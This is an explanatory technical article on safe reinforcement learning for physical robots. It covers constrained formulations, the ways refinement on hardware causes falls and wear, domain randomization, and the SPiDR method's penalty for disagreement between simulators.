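# Safe learning on physical robots: limiting unsafe exploration when a policy is refined on or near the target robot

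## How robots learn by trial and error, and what safety during learning means

In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trial and error. The robot acts, a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to make higher scores more likely. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes how practice in simulators, where a crash does no damage, has produced quadrupeds that cross rough ground and drones that beat human champions at racing. On a physical robot, each trial is a real movement with an unknown outcome, which may be a fall, a collision or an injury. Real trials also use up equipment, energy and supervisors' time, and a failure can leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue its original plan, as the survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes. Safe learning on physical robots is the study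 of how to prevent such harm, or at least keep it rare, while the robot continues to learn.

### The learning loop

In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) put human shoes on a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized commercial quadruped, and had it adapt its walk to them. Fifty times a second, the robot receives 47 numbers: its trunk's rotational velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the trunk, the velocity an operator has commanded, the position and speed of each of its twelve joints, its previous action, and a clock signal that paces the gait. These numbers stand for the **state**, the situation of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. They are only an observation of the state, because the robot cannot directly measure, for example, the friction under its feet. The **policy**, a neural network, maps the 47 numbers to an **action**, here a target offset for each of the twelve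 joints, which a faster onboard controller carries out.

After each action the robot receives a **reward**, a single number. In simulation, Tsuruhara and colleagues rewarded the robot mainly for matching the commanded velocity, and also for posture, foot clearance and smooth motion. They ended the trial, with a penalty of 200 points, if the trunk tilted by more than 70 degrees or anything other than a foot made contact with a force above 10 newtons. Each trial, called an **episode**, runs from a starting position to a fall or a time limit. A **reset** then puts the robot back in a starting position. This takes one line of code in a simulator, but on hardware a person usually has to pick the robot up.

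Where does anything new come from in this loop? The policy's output is an average action and a spread, and the robot executes a random sample from that range. This noise is the **exploration**: without it the robot would repeat itself and gather no evidence about alternatives. When a sampled action turns out better than expected, the algorithm shifts the policy towards it. "Better than expected" requires an expectation, and a second network, the **critic**, supplies one by predicting the future reward from each state $s$:

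$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below one. With the 0.99 used on the Go2, a reward two seconds away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

Algorithms differ in whether they reuse data from old trials, which matters on a robot because every trial is a chance to fall. The Go2 learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an **on-policy** method, which learns only from trials of the current policy. The robot walks for 256 steps, about five seconds. The algorithm updates the policy and the critic from those steps, then discards them because they came from the old policy. After 117 such rounds the robot has taken some 30,000 steps, or ten minutes of walking. An **off-policy** method such as soft actor-critic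 stores every step in a replay buffer and keeps learning from it. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 100 training runs on three robots, states that reusing old data often cuts the number of trials by an order of magnitude. PPO remains the usual choice in simulation, where trials are easy to run in large numbers. *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026), which used PPO to refine jumping on a real Go2, describes PPO's inability to reuse earlier data as a significant bottleneck.

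### From the simulator to the target robot

Few engineers start this loop on the target robot. They first train a policy in simulation or on recorded demonstrations of the task, then copy it to the robot and sometimes continue training there, a step called refinement. For the Go2, the simulated stage collected 30 million steps from 4,096 copies of the robot running in parallel. A single real robot would need about a week of continuous walking to collect as many. Robots can also learn from scratch on hardware, and Tsuruhara and colleagues cite a quadruped that learned to walk that way in 20 minutes. However, As and colleagues regard this approach as "likely to be highly unsafe and time-consuming" in general, and wasteful when the early mistakes could be made in a simulator.

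A policy trained in simulation may need refinement because simulators are wrong in places. They simplify how feet and grippers make contact, use estimated friction values, and rarely model how the battery's voltage drops under load, which weakens the motors. This mismatch is the simulation gap. Aljalbout and colleagues call it the *reality gap* and separate it from the *performance gap*, the difference between a policy's scores in simulation and in reality. Only the performance gap has to close, because a sufficiently robust policy can work well even if its simulator was inaccurate. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) moved a walking policy from simulation to a Unitree Go1 quadruped without refinement. It tracked velocity about as well as the robot's built-in controller and recovered better from large disturbances.

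Other transfers go worse. Told to walk backwards at 0.30 metres per second, the Go2 managed 0.15 barefoot and 0.10 in shoes; after refinement in the shoes it reached 0.25, so the extra training also made up for some error that had nothing to do with footwear. Liu, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives figures for a robot arm that plays air hockey. It scored on 86% of attempts in simulation, on 12% when the same policy first ran on the real table, and on 71% after 3,000 real episodes, about 24 hours of practice. Performance also fell on all three machines that As and colleagues tested. Their arm found the cube it was meant to lift but often failed to grasp it, and their race car overshot its parking spot. (The third machine, a quadruped, is weaker evidence, because they had deliberately limited the range of commands in its simulated training to leave room for improvement.)

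The case for refinement is therefore strongest where a task depends on contact or camera images, or where the hardware has changed. There is also a case for refining walking policies. *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (Smith, Kew and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody can list in advance every surface a robot will meet. The paper describes an early system that refined a simulation-trained quadruped on grass, carpet and foam. Domain randomization, which trains a policy across many simulators with randomly varied physics, widens the range of conditions the policy can handle, but some conditions will still lie outside that range.

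### Rewards, costs and budgets

One way to try to make refinement safe is to subtract points for accidents. In simulation, the Go2's reward subtracted 200 points for a fall and gave at most one point per step for tracking the commanded linear velocity. A fall therefore cancelled four seconds of perfect tracking, in addition to the reward lost when the episode ended. An owner can't work out from these weights how many falls to expect. On the real robot, Tsuruhara and colleagues dropped the penalty and every other term except velocity tracking, because keeping the extra terms had pushed the policy towards standing still or walking timidly.

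The standard alternative keeps the two quantities apart. A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of the learning loop: states, actions, rewards, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A **constrained Markov decision process** adds a cost $c(s,a)$, which counts unsafe events, and a budget $d$. In the notation of Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for episodes of $T$ steps, the problem is

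$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d.$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most $d$. The expectation averages over starting positions and random disturbances along the way. For the quadruped, $c$ could equal 1 at the step where it falls and 0 otherwise, so that $d$ is the acceptable average number of falls per episode. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a version with no fixed end, in which later costs count for less. They see an advantage in separating cost from reward, since a learner can no longer get a high score through harmful behaviour.

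### Safe at the end, safe on average, or safe at every moment

The formula constrains a single policy, but learning produces a long series of them, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_N$, one for each training episode. People who call a learning method safe may have any of three requirements in mind.

| Demand | Condition | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A safe final policy | $J_c(\pi_N)\le d$ | Any number of accidents during training |
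| A safe policy in every training episode | $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ for every $n$ | Accidents in single episodes, at a limited average rate |
| No unsafe state at any moment | $c(s_t,a_t)=0$ at every step, with probability 1 | Only harm that the cost does not count |

Most algorithms for constrained problems aim at a safe final policy. Vignola and colleagues observe that such algorithms ensure safety only once learning has converged, and Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find that the common methods generally do not satisfy their constraints during learning. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it is most of the problem when a policy is refined on hardware, because the harm happens before the final policy exists. Wendl and colleagues tolerate poor performance while the robot learns but require it to satisfy the safety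 constraint in every episode, as an owner probably would.

Researchers use "safe exploration" for conditions of different strength, so one has to read the formula to know what a method guarantees. Liu reserves the term for methods that respect a constraint at every time step, and uses "safe policy learning" for those that produce a safe policy by the end of learning. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues also write "safe exploration", but they constrain the expected cost of each episode, which is a much weaker condition than Liu's.

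Every policy used in training can satisfy a limit on expected cost while the robot still falls often. Suppose each fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so there is at most one per episode, and the limit is $d=0.1$. A policy that falls in one episode out of ten has an expected cost of exactly 0.1, so it satisfies the constraint. If every policy in training is like this, the chance of at least one fall in 20 episodes is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, and the expected number of falls over 100 episodes is ten.

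Expected cost is harder to interpret when it counts time steps instead of accidents. For example, suppose a quadruped in a small room incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends touching a wall. One policy touches the wall for a single time step in every episode. Another hits it in only one episode out of 50, but then stays against it for 50 time steps. Both have an expected cost of 1 per episode, so a budget of 1 allows both, although the chance of a collision in a given episode is 100% for the first and 2% for the second.

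An owner who cares about the chance of any collision can state that directly, as a limit on the probability that an episode contains an unsafe state. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this form as quite challenging to solve directly, so that most earlier work falls back on approximations or extra assumptions. One of the approximations they describe limits the expected number of unsafe steps instead, and rests on this inequality:

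$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe state in the episode})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

Limiting the average number of unsafe steps per episode to 0.02 therefore guarantees a collision probability of at most 2%. It also rules out the policy that collides in one episode out of 50, which meets the 2% limit but averages one unsafe step per episode. Using this limit in place of the probability limit is safe but needlessly strict, which is why Mestres and colleagues stress that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent and extend their algorithm to handle probabilities directly.

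### Why safe exploration needs prior knowledge

Data alone cannot guarantee safety from the first episode. Before the robot has moved, it has no data to rule out any law of motion, and for any action, some possible law makes that action end in a crash. Vignola and colleagues state formally that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions on the unknown dynamics. Even holding still may be unsafe, since a quadruped on a slope may slide.

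Suppose a robot stands half a metre from a wall, and its simulator predicts that a certain command moves it 10 centimetres forward. If its designers know that the prediction is never off by more than 5 centimetres, they can certify three such commands as safe in advance, because three carry the robot at most 45 centimetres. They cannot certify a fourth, because four might carry it 60. Without the error bound, they cannot certify even the first command. Trying the command once and measuring 11 centimetres would not solve this, because the next attempt starts closer to the wall, and the designers can use the measurement to predict its outcome only if they assume that similar situations have similar outcomes.

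Wendl and colleagues write this kind of knowledge as a set of plausible models,

$$\mathcal{F}_0=\{f : |f(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)|\le u(s,a)\},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state and $u$ bounds its error. To this they add a prior policy, a cautious one whose expected cost stays within the budget under every model in the set. The robot needs both. The bound limits what a single action can do, while the prior policy ensures that an acceptable way to continue exists afterwards. Other methods ask for different knowledge, and Liu argues that safety throughout training generally takes a lot of it: the constraints, the dynamics or a backup policy.

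Many working systems do not explicitly define such a set. Tsuruhara and colleagues started with a policy that could already walk, added trainable parts that initially changed nothing, and steered the robot towards random targets inside a three-by-two-metre box. They report that the robot never left the box, needed no emergency intervention and suffered no damage. This is encouraging, but the result covers one robot over roughly ten minutes of walking and is not backed by a bound on the robot's dynamics.

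Where a method relies on a bound, someone has to supply it from outside the simulator, because $u$ measures what the simulator gets wrong. If the true error is larger than the bound, the certificate no longer holds, and this cannot be detected from the mathematics. In a practical example of this difficulty, Daneshmand and colleagues found that learning the limits of the safe region purely in simulation was often ineffective because the learned limits did not match real contact with the ground, so they relied on a region drawn by hand instead.

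## How refinement on a real robot causes damage

A policy trained in simulation usually works to some degree on the target robot. Refining it there can cause a fall or a collision, either because the algorithm deliberately adds noise to the robot's actions or because an update makes the policy worse. Some damage also builds up without any accident, as gears, joints and cables wear.

### Random actions and worn parts

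Exploration noise is usually a fresh random number for every motor at every time step. At 50 decisions a second, it may push a motor one way and, 20 milliseconds later, the other way. This does no harm in a simulator. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on a humanoid robot's flexible neck, which four tendons pull into position. They had limited the force in each tendon to between 10 and 40 newtons, but this did not limit how often the force changed. They had to stop the run early because the rapid changes were rubbing the tendons against their bearings and would have broken them.

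*RealAnt* (2020), which presents a low-cost four-legged robot for learning experiments, warns that hard impacts can break 3D-printed parts and strip gears, and that continuous random actions can overheat a motor's electronics and destroy them. The Open Ant, a similar robot weighing 1.2 kilograms, learns to walk from scratch in about an hour, starting with purely random movement. In *The Open Ant* (2026), Lupu, Spieler and colleagues cut this random phase from 5,000 steps to 2,000, or about four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the robot.

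Smoother noise, in which each random push resembles the one before, reduces the wear but brings a different risk. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, drove a simulated arm with noise alone and measured its jerk as the average of

$$\|a_t-2a_{t-1}+a_{t-2}\|^2,$$

which is zero when the command $a_t$ changes at a steady rate. Strongly correlated noise cut the jerk from 2.35 to 0.12. It also carried the gripper farther, because successive pushes no longer cancelled out: in episodes of 50 steps, the greatest distance from the start rose from 25 to 61 centimetres on average. An arm that explores smoothly is therefore easier on its gears but more likely to reach something it can hit.

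Some tasks require contact. A robot learning to push a peg into a hole, for example, has to touch the hole's edges. While exploring in such tasks, a robot can collide too hard, jam or damage the workpiece (Zhang, 2026, *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence*).

### Updates that make a working policy worse

Even a robot that moves smoothly can be damaged after the algorithm updates its policy. Each update uses only a little data, which for the Go2 in shoes was about five seconds of walking. An awkward step that happened to come before a good stretch can therefore look like an improvement, and the update makes that step more likely. Because one network computes all the actions, an update based on one situation also changes what the robot does in others.

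Daneshmand and colleagues warn that a policy may degrade temporarily or permanently during refinement. When Lupu and colleagues trained from scratch, both in simulation and on the real Open Ant, the reward occasionally dropped to almost nothing in the middle of a run and later recovered, and they do not know why. The Open Ant is low and light, and with its full range of knee motion it can keep walking after rolling onto its back, but a humanoid would probably fall during a similar lapse.

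Off-policy algorithms have a further weakness, because they move the policy towards the actions that the critic rates highest. The critic here is a function $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and its predictions are guesses for actions missing from its training data. Suppose a quadruped's usual step is worth 10 and the critic rates it correctly, while twenty untried variations are each worth 5 but have ratings scattered between 0 and 12. The update moves the policy towards the variation rated 12 because the critic overestimates it most. Once the robot has tried that step, the new data correct the rating. This is how learning is supposed to work in a simulator, but a real robot may fall when it tries the step.

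Moving from simulation to hardware produces many such errors at once. As and colleagues point out that the critic can be wrong even about familiar actions, because the same action in the same state now has different consequences. The policy also drifts into states that the simulated data barely cover, where the critic's ratings are even less accurate. Updates based on those ratings push the policy further into such states, a process they call a "downward spiral". They measured the critic's errors during such a collapse in a simulated race car with slightly altered physics and found that overestimates became widespread as performance fell.

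Their analysis also shows how the critic's error gets into the policy. To a first approximation, a single policy update satisfies

$$\|\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{eq}}\|\;\le\;\beta_\pi\,\|C\|\,q^{M}\,\|e\|.$$

The left side is the distance between the policy's new parameters $\theta$ and the parameters $\theta^{\mathrm{eq}}$ that a fully adapted critic would have produced. On the right side, $e$ is the critic's distance from full adaptation, $C$ measures how strongly the policy update depends on the critic, and $\beta_\pi$ is the policy's learning rate. Each critic update multiplies this error by a factor $q<1$, and there are $M$ critic updates before each policy update. Switching to hardware suddenly makes $e$ large, and with $M=1$ most of that error remains when the policy changes.

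The experiments on real robots fit this account. With one policy update per critic update and a shared learning rate, the arm, the quadruped and the race car all failed to improve. They improved when the policy was updated only once per 20 critic updates, at a lower learning rate. So the collapse results partly from common default settings and can be avoided when learning on hardware.

### Safety signals that share the policy's errors

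A safety critic is a second network trained to predict failures and stop the policy in time. If it is trained in the same simulator as the policy, it learns the same mistakes, so Daneshmand and colleagues call relying on its signal potentially "perilous".

Suppose a race car's tyres have a friction coefficient of 0.8 in a simulator but 0.5 on the real floor. From a speed $v$, the car needs a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$ to stop, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. At 4 metres per second, that is 1.0 metre in the simulator and 1.6 metres in reality. A policy trained in this simulator may start braking 1.2 metres from a wall, and a safety critic trained in the same simulator will classify this as safe, because every simulated car that braked there stopped in time. The real car hits the wall at about 2 metres per second. The safety critic would be a useful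 check if its errors were unrelated to the policy's, but here both underestimate the stopping distance because they learned from the same simulator.

Training in simulation can even teach a policy to exploit the simulator's flaws. In early experiments by Lupu and colleagues, simulated robots earned high rewards by jittering their feet, which slid them forward in the simulator but not on the real floor. A safety critic trained in that simulator would not have learned that jittering wears out gears, because simulators do not include gear wear unless someone programs it in.

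Data from the real robot can correct a safety critic, but the most informative data come from failures. *Leave no Trace* (2017), which studies how robots can learn to reset themselves, acknowledges that a robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset.

### Delays between sensing and acting

A robot keeps moving while the policy computes its next action, whereas a simulator can pause. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) defines latency as the delay between a sensor's measurement and the motors carrying out the resulting action, and gives a range of milliseconds to seconds. A robot tipping over at 60 degrees per second with a latency of 40 milliseconds tilts another 2.4 degrees before its correction begins. Any safety check that uses the same measurement is late by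 the same amount.

Latency also disrupts learning. With a 40-millisecond delay and 50 decisions a second, two earlier actions are still on their way to the motors when the policy chooses the next one. The robot's next state depends on those two actions, but the observation usually does not include them. This breaks the assumption behind a Markov decision process, and the algorithm may attribute an outcome to the wrong action. In tests described in *How to Train Your Robot*, two off-policy algorithms, soft actor-critic and QT-Opt, learned efficiently without latency but failed as it increased. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise reports that latency and incomplete observations significantly degraded learning on Minitaur, a small quadruped. When learning is slower, the robot needs more trials and has more chances to fall.

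The delay can change even when the robot stays the same. Lupu and colleagues noticed that learning performance varied with the computer running the algorithm, even though they kept the time step fixed.

### How small chances add up

None of these causes has to act often, because a robot makes so many decisions. At 50 a second, it makes 180,000 in an hour. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, and the robot resumes after each one, the expected number of failures per hour is

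$$180{,}000\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=18.$$

If a robot takes 180,000 actions in an hour, the chance of failure per action must be below 1 in 180,000 to keep the expected number of failures below one. If every action has the same chance $p$ of failing, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in $N$ actions is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p=1/180{,}000$ and $N=180{,}000$, this is still 63%. Reducing it to 1% requires a chance of about 1 in 18 million per action.

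The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, but the expected number of failures doesn't, because averages add either way. Real failures tend to cluster because one cause can affect many consecutive actions. A bad update stays in use until another replaces it, a loose screw stays loose, and a robot that has lost its balance is in danger for many decisions in a row. Suppose a robot runs for nine hours out of ten without a failure and has 180 failures in the tenth. The average is still 18 an hour, but an observer who watches one of those ten hours at random has a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

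A short run without accidents is weak evidence that a robot is learning safely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) reports that a quadruped with a backup policy for dangerous moments did not fall once in 45 minutes of learning an energy-saving gait. But a robot that falls four times an hour on average, at independent moments, would also get through 45 minutes without a fall about one time in 20, and more often if its falls cluster. A clean record on one task is also a poor guide to the next. The quadruped in the study fell a few times, though fewer than five, in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs.

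### Failures that need a person

Some failures delay learning by only a few seconds. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term **intervention-requiring failure** for those that a robot cannot readily undo by itself, so that learning stops until a person repairs, replaces or resets something. Its examples include breaking a fragile object, knocking an item out of reach and damaging the arm in a collision. Whether an event counts also depends on the robot. A quadruped's fall, for example, counts only if the robot cannot stand up again.

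The category measures interruption rather than harm. *Leave no Trace* counts all manual resets as equally bad and names this as a limitation, since breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of the workspace. Harm can also occur without an interruption, as when a gear wears a little or an arm bruises someone and keeps moving. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm to people, to the robot, to the objects it handles and to its environment. These kinds of harm need different sensors and limits. A robot can detect its own fall from its tilt, but it needs a camera or a force sensor to detect a cracked cup, and a collision that leaves the robot intact may still injure a person.

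Experiments often count rule violations instead of actual damage. Li and colleagues had a real robot arm push an object that they assumed to be fragile, and they counted any contact with a wall as breakage. This makes the test inexpensive to repeat, but their failure counts don't measure how often objects actually break.

Each intervention also brings a person within reach of the machine. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) notes that resets after falls can substantially lengthen training, and *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) describes high labour costs for humanoids, which easily lose their balance during exploration. Some of the risk comes from the reset itself. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a small quadruped, D'Kitty, that waited for a person to set it upright and started the next episode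 when its sensors indicated that it was standing. Sometimes the detection was wrong, and the episode began before the reset was complete. A program filtered out such episodes, which protected the training data but not the person resetting the robot. An early start may be a nuisance with a robot as small as D'Kitty, but a full-sized arm or humanoid could injure the person.

### Documented damage

Papers on robot learning report rewards in detail but often mention repairs only in passing, so there are few records of actual damage. The D'Kitty experiment ran for 20 hours over three days, and the paper reports that random exploration made it necessary to tighten screws and sometimes replace motors, without giving a count. The robots collected about 300,000 steps at ten steps a second, or a little over eight hours of movement, so maintenance, resets and other pauses took up more than half the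 time. Robots that shared the space could also collide, and the risk grew as they learned to move. About two-fifths of the way through, the experimenters left only one robot in the area.

Lupu and colleagues give the most detailed account of such damage. While developing the Open Ant, they found a fractured hip cover, cracks in a leg housing and the outer shell, worn plastic gears, and holes worn in the feet. In a cheaper version of the robot, the knee motors repeatedly gave overheating warnings. One leg broke during training, possibly partly because of a missing screw, and training stopped for about ten minutes while someone repaired it. (The captions conflict on whether this happened during the five 80-minute runs of a simple on-policy algorithm or during the experiments with soft actor-critic.) Wear also changed the learning problem, as the feet lost material and dust from the wooden floor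 altered their grip. A policy that was safe at the start of a run may therefore become less safe even if it isn't updated.

How much damage a fall does depends heavily on the robot. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that falls will quickly damage Minitaur. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) recorded 38 falls of a light two-legged robot, some on concrete, with only two hardware failures, which it attributes to loose screws and glue. After most falls, the robot was walking again within five seconds. Because these falls occurred throughout the project and not just during learning, they indicate how much damage a fall does to a sturdy robot but don't show how often learning causes falls.

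These figures probably understate the risk to other robots. The Open Ant has deliberately oversized motors and parts that its owners can reprint, and the Berkeley robot was designed to survive impacts. Researchers are also more likely to publish a run that finished than one that wrecked the robot. Raffin and colleagues, for example, describe the neck experiment they had to stop in a single sentence of their paper. The figures also cover only damage to machines, so they can't be used to estimate how often learning robots injure people. That would require accident records from laboratories and workplaces, and the number of hours the robots ran.

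## Training in simulation so that the robot need not explore

A robot can avoid the risks of exploration noise and bad updates if its policy is trained entirely in a simulator. Engineers then copy the policy to the robot and leave it unchanged, which roboticists call **zero-shot transfer**. The simulation gap remains, so training has to prepare the policy for conditions that the simulator gets wrong.

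### Domain randomization

Domain randomization prepares a policy by training it in many different simulators. Engineers list the physical properties they are unsure about, such as the robot's mass, the friction under its feet, the strength of its motors and the delay of its sensors, and choose a plausible range for each. A program draws a value from every range, sets up a simulator with those values, and repeats this for thousands of simulated robots. All of them run the same policy, and the algorithm updates it from their combined experience. Gao and colleagues write the goal as

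$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is one set of physical values, $p$ is the distribution from which the program draws them, and $J$ is the expected total reward of the policy $\pi_\theta$ in the simulator with those values. The policy usually has no direct measurement of $\xi$, so it has to find behaviour that works reasonably well across the whole range.

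The race car in the earlier example learned to brake on a simulated floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and hit the wall on a real floor with 0.5. Suppose its designers vary the simulated coefficient between 0.4 and 0.8, and the policy learns to stop in every simulator. At 4 metres per second, the car must start braking 2.0 metres before the wall, which is its stopping distance on the most slippery simulated floor. It then stops in time on the real floor. On a floor with good grip, however, it brakes twice as far from the wall as it needs to. On a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.3, it needs 2.7 metres to stop, so it still crashes.

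Choosing the ranges is therefore a compromise. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three settings for a humanoid. The error in its forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with moderate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important properties as accurately as practical and randomizing only the remaining uncertainty. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe a 2018 case in which varying the physics did not transfer a quadruped's gait until the researchers also improved their model of the motors.

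Some policies estimate the missing values while they run. He and Xu also cover rapid motor adaptation, in which a small network infers the current conditions from the robot's recent movements. A Unitree A1 quadruped used this method to adjust its walk within a fraction of a second, with no further training.

Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an industrial walking controller trained in simulation. A single policy learned to control thousands of simulated Figure 02 humanoids with different physical parameters, on varied terrain and through changes in motor behaviour, trips, slips and shoves. It was rewarded for imitating human walking, matching a commanded speed and saving power, and gathered years of simulated experience in a few hours. On the real robot, a fast torque controller compensates for errors in the simulated motors. Ten robots walked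 using the same network without individual tuning. Figure acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots. It also gives no fall rate for the real ones, so the demonstration is good evidence that zero-shot walking is practical but gives little indication of how safe it is.

### Why averaging over simulators can hide danger

Domain randomization maximises the average reward across simulated variations of the robot and its environment. Limiting the average cost, the obvious way to add safety, can still allow a policy that is dangerous on the target robot.

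Suppose the race car is allowed to crash in at most 15% of episodes, averaged across the simulators. Braking later saves time, so the policy gets more reward by braking late. If it brakes 1.8 metres before the wall, the car stops in every simulator with a friction coefficient above about 0.45 and crashes in the others. With coefficients spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, it crashes in 13% of the simulators, which is within the limit. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.42, the car crashes in every episode, even though that coefficient is within the training range.

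The simulators can also share an error. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a robot chooses once between a bold action and a cautious one, then stays forever in one of two states. One state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. Suppose that in every simulator the bold action leads to the costly state with probability 0.6 and the cautious action with probability 0.5, but both probabilities are really 0.1 higher. With a discount factor of 0.9, the costs in the costly state add up to 9, so the bold action has an expected cost of 5.4 in simulation and 6.3 in reality. If the budget is 5.4, training selects the bold action because it earns more reward, and the robot exceeds its budget, whereas the cautious action would have met it exactly.

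Adding simulators with the same error would not help here, and widening the ranges may not either. In a simulated test, As and colleagues trained a race car with throttle settings between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in steps to between 0.1 and 0.9. They evaluated each policy in a more realistic simulator that included tyre forces, and the car exceeded its budget even with the widest range.

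### Adding a cost for disagreement between simulators

SPiDR, the method that this paper proposes, keeps domain randomization but makes the policy pay for going where the simulators are unreliable. It starts from a bound on the cost of a policy $\pi$ on the real robot:

$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]\;+\;\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^\star)(s,a)\big].$$

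Here $C$ is expected total cost with later costs discounted, $\hat p_\xi$ is the law of motion in one simulator, and $p^\star$ is the real robot's law of motion. In words, the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus an allowance for model mismatch. The allowance depends on three quantities:

- $D_W$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far a simulator's predicted next states lie from the real ones. The bound averages it over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, so errors elsewhere do not matter.
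- $L_C$ limits how sharply the future cost can change between neighbouring states.
- $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how long an error can go on affecting later costs. It equals 99 for a discount factor of 0.99.

If designers knew the mismatch, they could build the allowance into the cost of every step:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\max_{\xi}D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^\star)(s,a).$$

The main theorem is that if a policy keeps this penalised cost within the budget in simulation, its true cost on the real robot also stays within the budget. This follows from the bound, because at every step the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch.

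Nobody can calculate $D_W$ without data from the real robot, so SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement between simulators. At every training step, $n$ simulators with different physical values predict the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm takes the variance of their predictions for each component $j$ of the state and adds these up:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}),\qquad \tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a).$$

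The designer chooses $\lambda$, the weight on disagreement. Training is otherwise ordinary domain randomization, and any algorithm for constrained problems can solve the resulting problem.

For example, suppose a car has to take a corner with an obstacle 1 metre to the outside of its lane. Three simulators, with low, medium and high grip, predict how far it will drift outwards at two speeds. The drift is the only component of the state, $\lambda$ is 5, the budget is 0.1, and no other step in the episode has a cost.

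| Speed | Drift, low grip | Drift, medium grip | Drift, high grip | Collision cost | $v$ | Penalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.80 m | 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 0 | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Slow | 0.20 m | 0.15 m | 0.10 m | 0 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The car misses the obstacle in all three simulators at either speed, so domain randomization allows both speeds and picks the faster one. SPiDR rejects the faster speed because its penalised cost of 0.3 exceeds the budget. If the real floor is more slippery than any simulated one and the fast car would drift 1.1 metres, SPiDR has prevented a collision that no simulator predicted. But the penalty depends on how much the simulators' predictions differ, so it can miss an error they all share. If the designers had forgotten to vary the grip and all three simulators predicted a drift of 0.5 metres, the variance would be zero and SPiDR would allow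 the faster speed.

The mathematical assumptions reflect this weakness. The theorem carries over to the practical version only if $\lambda v$ is at least as large as the penalty it replaces. To show when this can be true, As and colleagues assume that the state space is bounded and that the real robot behaves similarly to the mixture of all the simulators, which rules out any real outcome to which the mixture gives zero probability. They prove that, with high probability, the largest mismatch at a given state and action is at most a fixed multiple of $v$ plus two terms. The first is proportional to $\varepsilon$, a limit on how far reality and each simulator may lie from the mixture. The second arises because the variance comes from only $n$ simulators, and it shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Adding simulators therefore does not reduce the first term. A multiple of $v$ can cover that term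 only if the simulators always disagree at least slightly, which the proof assumes.

Another assumption is that neighbouring states have similar future costs. This is questionable for legged robots, because one degree of tilt can make the difference between recovering and falling. The bound can still hold, but with an $L_C$ so large that almost no policy would satisfy the penalised constraint. If none does, the problem has no solution, and As and colleagues suggest improving the simulator or learning safely on the robot.

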